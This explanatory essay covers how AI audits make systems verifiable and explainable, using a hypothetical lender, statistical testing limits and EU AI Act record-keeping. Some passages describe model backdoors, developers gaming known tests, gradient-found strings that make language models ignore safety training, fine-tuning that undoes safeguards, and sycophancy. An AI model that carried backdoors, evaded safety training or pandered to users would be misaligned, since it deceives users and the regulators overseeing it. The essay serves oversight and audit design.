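# How audits make AI systems verifiable and explainable to regulators and the public

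## What it means to verify and to explain an AI system

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or criteria. An auditor might ask whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or whether a company ran the safety tests it advertises. AI auditing is a young field, but *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders needed a check on professional managers, who knew far more about the business than its owners did.

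A regulator of AI is in much the same position as those shareholders. The provider, the company that builds or offers the system, has the code, the training data, the test results and the staff who remember why they chose one design over another. The regulator has only what the provider tells it and what anyone can see from outside. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, finds similar gaps in information all along the chain from developer to citizen. An employer who buys a hiring system may not know whether the people in its training data resemble the employer's own applicants, and the applicants may not know that the employer uses an AI system. Developers may not know how customers use their product, so they can make false claims about it without lying.

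A hypothetical lender has trained a model on its past loans, and the model now approves or refuses every application. The lender tells its regulator that the model does not discriminate between ethnic groups. The regulator has to decide whether to believe the lender, though it did not build the model and usually cannot inspect it. A refused applicant instead wants to know why the model refused their application.

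### Claims that an outsider can check

The lender's claim is hard to test as it stands because nobody has specified what would count as discrimination. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. By the time the report appeared, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of comparing those principles with the organisations' conduct. Some of the report's sample claims are much easier to check than others. If a company promises to follow written data-usage protocols, an auditor can compare them with what the company does, but a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests gives the auditor almost nothing to check.

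Verifiability means that someone who does not trust the provider can check whether a claim about the system is true. It does not require certainty. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verifiability from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof, and concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

The lender can make its claim checkable by including a number, such as the demographic parity gap. This is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision. If the model approves 640 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B, the gap is 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04, or four percentage points. If the lender claims that the gap stayed below five points last year, its own records could show that the claim is false.

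Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out such cases as claims, evidence and arguments, and the 2020 report borrows this scheme. For the lender, the claim is the small gap and the evidence is the file of decisions. The weak part is the argument that this evidence shows the model does not discriminate. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Because the parity gap compares totals, it could be small even if two applicants with the same finances got different answers because of their ethnicity.

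Checking a provider's claims does little good if the claims are trivial. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. They want auditors to verify specific claims, meaning to confirm whether they are true, and also to evaluate the company against standards it did not write. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have audited hiring tools under a New York City law, ask in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* for criteria precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence available during the audit.

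A third-party audit is an audit by a body outside the audited company, whoever pays for it. Researchers disagree about which auditors count as outside. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count any auditor with a contract with the company as internal, even a separate firm. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor paid by the company as external if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The same firm doing the same work could therefore be internal in one paper and external in the other, so readers who see only the phrase "independent audit" need to find out who paid.

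### Explainability, transparency and auditability

An AI system is explainable if the reasons for its behaviour can be stated in terms a given audience understands. NTIA distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a system made its decisions, from transparency, which concerns what the system did. More often, though, transparency means disclosure. The 2020 report uses the word for making information about a developer's operations or systems available to people inside and outside the organisation, while the 2026 report reserves it for information that is fully public.

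Disclosure alone neither verifies nor explains an AI system. If the lender published every parameter of its model, the refused applicant still wouldn't know the reason for the refusal, and the regulator would still have to find out whether the published model is the one that refuses loans. Brundage and colleagues add in the 2026 report that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

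Auditability concerns whether a system can be examined. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines it as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete questions, such as who created a model or what its developers did about bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) stresses that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. For example, a lender that keeps confidential records of every application, decision and model version is auditable, even if the public sees none of them and the lender's own engineers cannot explain a given refusal. Deleting its logs each month would make the lender much less auditable, however much it published.

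*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) treats explainability as relative to the person who has to check the decision, and offers no single scale for ranking explanations for all readers. A table of statistical weights may satisfy a bank examiner and mean nothing to the applicant. For any audience, the explanation should be faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the output rather than just a plausible story.

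### How verifying and explaining come apart

Cryptography provides the clearest example of how people can verify a claim about a system without understanding how it works. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that lets a model's owner prove to the public that the model meets a measure of fairness without revealing the model. Producing the proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which is closer to the lender's situation, describes proofs of the demographic parity gap on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The proved gap was within 0.0029 of the true one.

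A regulator with such a proof does not need to see the model or trust the lender to have calculated correctly. But the proof does not explain the result. It does not show whether a four-point gap comes from differences in income, from postcodes or from something the law forbids.

Rerunning a decision exactly may not explain it. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* gives the example of a bank that exactly repeats an automated money-laundering check and still cannot establish why the system escalated the case. Another bank might have a faithful explanation for refusing a mortgage but no longer have the historical data needed to reconstruct the refusal. The paper therefore assesses verifiability one decision at a time, since a lender can be fair across its whole portfolio and still be unable to substantiate its decision about one applicant.

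Explanations that nobody can check are the more troubling problem, because they are easy to accept. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote AI service to a club bouncer, who can turn a customer away and give any reason he likes. They prove that a user who receives a single explanation from such a service cannot tell whether it is true. Suppose the lender's model refuses a woman because of her ethnicity. The lender looks for a lawful rule that would also have refused her, finds "income below 30,000", and sends her that. She earns 28,000, so the false explanation is consistent with everything she can see.

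Even honest records cannot, on their own, establish the unrecorded reasons behind them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a general argument for this. Let o be everything on record and z an unrecorded reason behind it. The records determine only p(o), the distribution of what people observed. A theory about which reasons go with which records, q(z | o), gives a joint distribution p(o) · q(z | o). Summing this over all possible reasons returns p(o) whatever the theory, so every such theory fits the records equally well, and more records of the same kind will not show which one is correct.

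Suppose that in the lender's files everyone from one district earns less than 30,000, everyone else earns more, and the model refused everyone from that district and no one else. "Refuse low incomes" and "refuse that district" both match every decision on file, so an auditor can't distinguish the two rules using the files alone. Better access can sometimes solve this problem. Here, an auditor who could query the model would need to submit only one made-up application, from a high earner in the district.

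*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* concludes that regulators cannot certify an explanation by accuracy against recorded outcomes. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes splitting every explanation into a hypothesis, which is a claim about what some part of the model does, and the evidence for it, so that an auditor can verify the explanation like any other claim. Similarly, a patient can understand what a drug is supposed to do without understanding the evidence, which a pharmacologist can check without simplifying it.

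This is a sensible way to connect verification and explanation, though it depends heavily on the audience. The paper counts a claim as verifiable when the intended audience accepts some method of checking it as adequate. An applicant who cannot judge the method has to rely on someone who can, and experts may disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the view that an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It finds that explanations drawn from a model's internals change depending on how the analysis is done, even when each choice of analysis is defensible.

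### Material information

A regulator can receive a true claim with genuine evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion because something important is missing. Financial auditors have long addressed this problem through the concept of materiality. Under *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of US Securities and Exchange Commission staff, a fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable person. The US Supreme Court's test is whether a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information.

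A small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction. Some companies and auditors had come to assume that an error below 5% was immaterial, but the SEC staff accepted this only as a starting point.

The lender's figures show how this could work for an AI system. Suppose 50 refused applications from group B, about 2.4% of the full 2,050, never made it into the file. Restoring them lowers group B's approval rate from 60% to 57.1% (600 of 1,050) and widens the gap from 4 points to almost 7, which makes the claim that it stayed below five points false.

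For AI, material information means information whose absence or falsity could change a regulator's conclusion about the system. This definition is an analogy to what the SEC staff wrote about financial statements, where the reader was an investor. Mökander warns that the comparison between financial audits and AI audits has limits, since analogies can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. One such assumption is that everyone knows roughly what a complete set of documents looks like. Accountants have generally accepted principles that tell them this, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, which makes omissions hard to notice.

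An auditor has to confirm that the company has disclosed all the relevant systems, training runs and governance processes. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem in their 2026 report, and they see it as the core difficulty at high assurance levels. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on the access and time the auditor had.

### From the provider to the public

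Regulators and citizens learn much of what they know about an AI system from auditors, who can report only what the provider lets them see. Black-box access lets auditors only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and run any procedure on a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input). Outside-the-box access gives them information about how a system was built and is used, such as code, data, documentation and internal test results.

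At the lender, an auditor with black-box access could submit made-up applications. White-box access would let the auditor inspect the model itself, and outside-the-box access might uncover a memo recording the decision to give the model postcodes. How much access is enough is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for rigorous work. Companies are reluctant to grant access that could expose trade secrets or personal data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

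An audit is regulator-facing if its purpose is to inform a public authority, whether the authority runs it, orders it or receives its report. The authority most needs evidence it can rely on in enforcement, and in some places the law requires companies to keep such evidence and hand it over. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Data Protection Board, notes that an authority's inspection may differ from an audit because the authority may be looking for proof of an infringement. As proof, a complete file of the lender's decisions is more useful than a fluent account of how the model works.

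The refused applicant needs the reason for her own refusal, in words she can understand and contest, so the file is of little use to her. If the lender's figure for her income is wrong, a faithful explanation would let her challenge it, unlike a proof about the parity gap.

Most other people will never look at a decision file or receive an explanation. To decide whether to trust the lender, they will usually have to rely on an auditor's summary, and it is easy to read too much into one. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor had. For example, if the lender passes an audit of its parity gap, customers may well conclude that it is fair, a much broader claim than the auditor checked.

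Relying on auditors also raises the question of who checks them. Lam and colleagues discuss what the accounting scholar Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust", in which people who doubt the company come to doubt the auditor instead, and the auditor then needs auditing too. They think secrecy about procedures sustains this regress, because outsiders can't tell whether an audit was any good. Their framework requires auditors to use public criteria and to publish their results, at least in restricted form, so that the lender's customers could see which question the auditor had asked.

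## What testing alone can show, and what needs inside access

The simplest way for an outsider to examine an AI system is to use it, as an auditor with black-box access does. How much a regulator can learn this way depends on the claim being tested and how sure the regulator needs to be. Some of the limits are statistical and would apply even if the company being audited were completely honest.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

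In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for choosing between two rival claims on limited evidence. The auditor first writes the requirement as a function g of the system f, arranged so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For a limit of five points on the lender's parity gap, this gives

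g(f) = |approval rate for group A − approval rate for group B| − 0.05.

With approval rates of 64% and 60%, g is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so the lender complies. A gap of seven points would give +0.02, and the lender would fail.

If the claim concerns only last year's decisions and the file is complete, the auditor can check it by counting. But a regulator usually also wants to know how the model will treat future applicants, and for that the 2,000 decisions on file are a sample. Another 2,000 applicants from the same population might have produced a gap of two points or seven.

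The auditor therefore needs a presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. An auditor who presumes compliance reports that the lender complies unless there is strong enough evidence against it, and one who presumes non-compliance does the reverse. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law, and it can decide the result. With 1,000 decisions from each group, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval around the observed four points runs from just below zero to a little over eight. The auditor can't tell from this file whether the true gap is above or below five points, so the lender passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails otherwise. If the observed gap stayed at four points, the lender would need about 12,700 decisions from each group to overcome a presumption of non-compliance at the usual 5% level.

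The presumption also affects how much data a company wants to hand over. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant". They don't specify what the auditor should presume or what period the data must cover. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible. The rule also has a logical problem. A statistical test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one, so an employer with a perfectly fair tool could supply data indefinitely and never get a significant result in its favour.

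An auditor who presumes compliance can wrongly flag a system that complies (a false positive) or clear one that doesn't (a false negative). Auditors usually set the highest false positive rate they will accept, often 5%, and then look for the test that detects the most noncompliant systems within that rate. This rate is the audit's tolerance. It is separate from the five-point limit, which comes from the law or the lender's own claim.

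At a 5% tolerance, with 1,000 decisions from each group, the auditor would reject compliance only if the observed gap exceeded roughly 8.6 points. If a lender's true gap were seven points, the audit would catch it a little under a quarter of the time. A regulator who reads "no significant evidence of a breach" in such an audit learns very little, and would need to know the sample size to realise this.

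Both error rates are meaningful only if the auditor assumes something about where the applications come from. They also apply to each test separately. An auditor who checks 20 requirements, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, could have as much as a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm about a lender that meets them all.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

Many audits look for rare failures and find none. Suppose that a failure means refusing someone who meets all of the lender's written criteria, and that an auditor runs n independent tests without seeing one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

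p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They credited it to Hanley and limited it to samples above 30. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula with other confidence levels. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that learn by trial and error, it takes about 45 runs without a failure to establish with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

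With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the lender's failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a rate of 0.03%, 10 million applications would result in 3,000 wrongful refusals. The true number could easily be zero, but the tests haven't ruled out 3,000. To bring the bound down to ten, the auditor would need three million clean tests.

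Passing tests is almost no evidence that a system is free of very rare failures. A system with a fault that affects one application in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, while a flawless system has a 100% chance, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. For any fixed way of scoring outputs and any limit on the number of independent tests, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

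The scoring rule determines what the auditor counts as a failure. In the stress-testing study, the language model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Another model, Gemma, produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Both figures count toward the failure rate if the rule includes nonsense and missing refusals, but not if it covers only harmful outputs.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and some published results don't fit that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by large developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None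 of these counts can be used directly as n. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to interpret, because it could be 0.4% rounded down, or 40 failures in 10,000 tests. The paper used the earliest suitable result found from each developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

The bound applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose just 100 of the 10,000 test applications came from students. With no failures among those 100, the bound for students alone is about 3%. If the lender then advertises at universities and students come to make up half of its 10 million applications, the tests no longer rule out 150,000 wrongful refusals of students. People trying to make a system fail create a bigger mismatch, because they look for the inputs that ordinary testing misses.

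### What queries miss

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why even extensive testing falls short. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Some faults are almost impossible to guess, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. If the lender's model approved any application with a particular reference number, random testing would almost never reveal the backdoor, but a fraudster who knew the number could use it every time.

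The system may also have parts the auditor can't see. The lender might run applications through a fraud filter, then the model, then a rule that favours existing customers. An auditor who sees only final decisions can't tell which part refused someone. Chatbots often have separate filters for users' messages and the model's replies, so an auditor may see a chatbot refuse a dangerous request without learning whether the model itself refused or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters a great deal if somebody steals the model and runs it without the filters.

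Black-box results can also mislead because they depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chose. A developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Even an accurate finding may not help anyone fix the problem. If an auditor finds that a model refuses too many people from one district, the cause could be the postcode itself, an error in the training data or a poor choice of what the model should predict. With black-box access, the main remedy is to train the model further on the cases it got wrong, which may remove the symptom while leaving the cause in place. Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid language models' built-in safety measures.

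The paper also warns that a weak audit can give the public false confidence and discourage closer scrutiny. As of early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the leading systems had relied on black-box access, and the paper cautions that regulators might make this the standard.

### What inside access adds

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures efficiently. With access to the inside of a neural network, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. For the lender's model, the auditor could start from an approved application and use gradients to find the smallest change that turns it into a refusal. If changing the postcode is enough, the auditor could discover this in minutes, whereas testing thousands of random applications might miss it.

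Gradients are harder to use on text, since words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, but researchers have used them to find strings of apparent nonsense that make language models ignore their safety training. A person writing test prompts would be very unlikely to think of these strings. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models, came from running a white-box search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Auditors with white-box access can also disturb a model's internal activations. If the model still behaves well, the auditor has somewhat stronger evidence about its worst-case behaviour, though these methods are still developing.

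Auditors can also use white-box access to look for what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot answers differently depending on whether users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare conversations for signs of pandering, and there will always be more conversations to try. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier, a simple program that sorts cases into categories, to identify the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, this is better evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way, because the activations do not seem to contain the information it would need.

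The example is persuasive only if the classifier fails, because success shows that the information is present but not that the chatbot uses it. Failure may be rare in capable systems, since any chatbot that can correctly answer "what did I say my politics were?" must have the information somewhere. A classifier may also fail because it is too crude. The test would suit the lender better: if no classifier could recover applicants' ethnicity from the model's activations, it would be hard to see how the model could be discriminating by ethnicity. Later experiments on large models have taken this kind of inspection much further.

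White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. An auditor can fine-tune a model to find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or only dormant, which matters for any model that others may modify.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors answer different questions, mostly about how the system was developed. For example, around 2017 Facebook's News Feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. An outsider could have scrolled through the feed for months without learning about this weighting. The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The problem went undetected until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure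 might have pushed Facebook to justify the weighting or drop it.

Training data can be just as revealing. Researchers who examined widely used image datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. With internal test results, auditors can see where the developer has already looked and look elsewhere. Access to the developer's code can save them weeks of setting up a test. Documents also show who knew about a problem and what they did next, which helps a regulator decide whether a company acted responsibly.

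### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur accept much of this but still put black-box access first. They argue mainly that queries produce evidence about the actual system. Training data, training code and a model's general design are less direct evidence, because the same data or design can lead to models that behave quite differently. When the company X published the design of its recommendation system in 2023, readers could learn that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed, but not exactly how the system would behave. If an auditor submits a loan application and the lender's model refuses it, the auditor knows which model made the decision, assuming the lender has connected the auditor to the right one.

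Queries are also easy to repeat. To test a firm's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and have them judge a large set of applications, and those people could disguise their real preferences. An AI system can process the same applications in an afternoon. The auditor can test it before release and on situations that haven't yet arisen. The same test also works after the provider changes the model's design, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Regulators could therefore apply one procedure to many companies without needing specialists in each design.

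Companies risk less by allowing queries than by granting other kinds of access. An auditor who sees more of a system is closer to being able to rebuild it, and the training procedure is arguably its most valuable secret. This is partly why Cen and Alur set black-box access as the minimum, and they consider access to the entire development process often unnecessary. An audit procedure that has to work across many systems also can't depend on the peculiarities of each one.

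They return to the hypothesis test to decide what else an auditor needs. Once the auditor has fixed the requirement, the presumption and the tolerance, whether the available evidence could settle the matter is a statistical question. They think an audit under New York's hiring law requires a realistic picture of the applicants but perhaps only black-box access to the tool, because the law concerns the tool's effects and the auditor can estimate selection rates by sampling. Checking other requirements, such as whether a model has really "unlearned" someone's data, takes more than black-box access.

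They overstate their case when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A few pages later, they list manipulation by developers as an unsolved problem. The guarantee holds only if the provider gives the auditor the same system that customers get and doesn't treat the auditor's queries differently.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always enough, because it can't reveal developers' intentions, which matter in much of US law, or show whether they followed good practice, and it gives an injured person little to base a complaint on. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, and describe white-box and outside-the-box access as necessary but not sufficient for rigour. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, since Cen and Alur count source code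 and training procedures as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as outside-the-box.

The remaining disagreement is about the default level of access, and the claim being audited should probably decide it. An auditor can check the lender's parity gap well with queries and a good sample of applicants. But no realistic number of queries is enough to check a claim that no application could ever trigger a particular fault, or that the lender never considered using ethnicity.

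### Reliable performance without a known mechanism

A more basic objection is that knowing how a system works matters less than knowing that it works. The philosopher Alex London made this argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and lithium has been used as a mood stabiliser for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. London thinks that in fields where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing of results deserves more trust than a theory about them. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", because patients may die if hospitals choose a less accurate system that is easier to understand.

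London's conditions for this are that regulators confine each system to the tasks on which testing has shown it to be reliable, and keep checking it afterwards. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the first condition matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. Accuracy tests on past records would not have exposed the problem, but an auditor who knew how the hospitals had treated the patients could have spotted it.

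Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnostic system helps patients only if doctors respond to it sensibly, and people often reject a good algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, particularly if they find it opaque. Some pathologists in one study didn't mind an inaccurate system, as long as it directed them to suspicious areas they could examine themselves. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. They do not want to ban opaque systems, and accept that such systems could do patients a lot of good.

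The comparison with medicines also supports more inside access than it first appears to. US regulators accept drugs whose mechanism is unknown, and FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) tells manufacturers that the label must say so. But a manufacturer can't win approval just by presenting good results. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA*, which governs new drug applications, it must submit reports of every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, including controlled trials it abandoned. It must also describe what the drug contains and how it is made, and supply samples on request so that government laboratories can repeat the tests.

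An AI developer under similar rules would give the regulator all its evaluations, including the failed ones, a full account of how it built the system, and a copy to test. London's argument is a good reason not to insist on an explanation of every mechanism, but it doesn't justify companies withholding their records. The argument is weakest for rare harms, where the 3/n rule means that even a long record of good results proves little. It also doesn't help the refused loan applicant, who won't be satisfied to hear that the model is usually right.

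### Four levels of assurance

If different claims need different access, readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this in their 2026 report on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They worry about audits that are right about what the auditor examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might find the lender's mortgage model fair without being told about its car-loan model, which is unfair. Or the lender might change a cut-off score the week after the audit, so the findings describe a system no longer in use.

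The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short examination of one system to permanent monitoring of a whole company. The second level includes grey-box access, which is partial access to a model's internals.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safety filters switched off if needed; a little internal information | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
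| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Possibly several million dollars a year |
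| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, on top of full access to the company | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly several million dollars a year |

Even at AAL-1, the auditor has more than plain black-box access and can see the probabilities behind the model's outputs as well as its written reasoning. The auditor still accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would need to state how long the testing lasted, for example that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

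At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations to see whether it ran them as described, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor could then catch a company that had reported only its best results, if the sampled areas were representative. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which shifts part of the burden of proof to the company.

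The upper levels are for cases where the company might be actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 requires auditors to follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the work. AAL-4 borrows from how arms-control treaties are verified. Several independent teams would carry out inspections, some unannounced, and take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need this to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

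The January 2026 report judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible at the time. Both levels require accounting for a company's computing power completely enough to reveal a large secret training run, which is technically hard. AAL-3 also requires thorough study of the internals of every model, and AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it has been running. Researchers had tested secure environments that protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The report guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. For now, it recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at AAL-2 would still assume that the company was not actively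 deceiving them.

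## The records that companies must keep and hand to regulators

Auditors who want to examine more than a system's outputs depend on the company's records. If a lender never recorded why it gave its model postcodes, an auditor won't find the reason even with access to all its files. Legislators have begun to specify which records AI companies must create, how long they must keep them and which authorities can demand them.

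### What each kind of record adds

Suppose the refused applicant complains to the regulator eight months later, after the lender has retrained its model twice. The regulator can query the current model many times and still not know for certain why the old one refused her.

The best place to start when checking a loan decision is the log, which software creates automatically as it runs. A good log contains the application as the model received it, the score, the time and the version of the model. Tests use made-up applications, so they can't show what the model received in a real applicant's case. The log might show that an applicant's income reached the model as 2,800 instead of 28,000. The model would then have worked normally, and the lender would need to fix its application form.

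If the income was right, the regulator can look up the version number in the change history, a dated list of what the lender altered, to see how the model used to refuse her differed from earlier and later ones. For example, the lender might have raised its cut-off score two days before she applied and lowered it again a month later, which testing the current model would not reveal.

The regulator can learn the lender's goal from the design documents. The lender might have built the model to predict whether borrowers will miss payments, or how much profit each will bring. Two such models could refuse mostly the same people, so an auditor might not be able to tell from the outputs which one the lender had built, let alone whether it had considered a fairer alternative.

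A description of the training data shows where the examples came from and who is missing. Lenders find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person, so a model trained on past loans has no outcomes for the people whom loan officers turned away. If those officers were prejudiced, the groups they were prejudiced against will be underrepresented in the data. Testing could show an auditor that the model treats some group badly, but without the description, the auditor would have to guess at this cause.

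Internal test results show what the lender knew before release. An auditor can measure a seven-point parity gap today, but needs the lender's own reports to learn that its engineers measured the same gap in January and a manager approved the release in February. A complete set of results also shows how many tests the lender ran, so the auditor can tell whether the advertised figure was typical or the best of 20.

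Incident reports show when the company learned of a problem and what it did next. If 40 customers had already complained that a lender had misread their incomes, a regulator would be much less willing to accept that the 41st case was an accident.

These records are far more useful if they refer to each other. If the log doesn't include a version number, the regulator can't match the refusal to an entry in the change history, and may be unable to explain it even if all six files are accurate.

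### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out such records in unusual detail. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. This legal category covers AI in certain products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. These uses include hiring, education, policing and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the category covers the lender's model.

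Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe the system's general logic, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also describe where the training data came from, how staff selected, labelled and cleaned that data, and the changes the provider makes to the system over its lifetime.

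Annex IV requires providers to document their testing metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and to include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Requiring all the reports stops a provider from handing over only the favorable ones, much as US law stops drug companies from leaving out abandoned trials. Investigators can question the people who signed. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

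Article 12 is looser. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but the Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Logs from other systems must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The lender could argue that its logs meet this requirement without containing each applicant's details, and its regulator might not discover that they fall short until it needed those details.

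The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an applicant complains after eight months, the log of her case may already be gone, even though the documentation is kept for ten years. Banks keep their logs under financial record-keeping rules, which may require a longer period.

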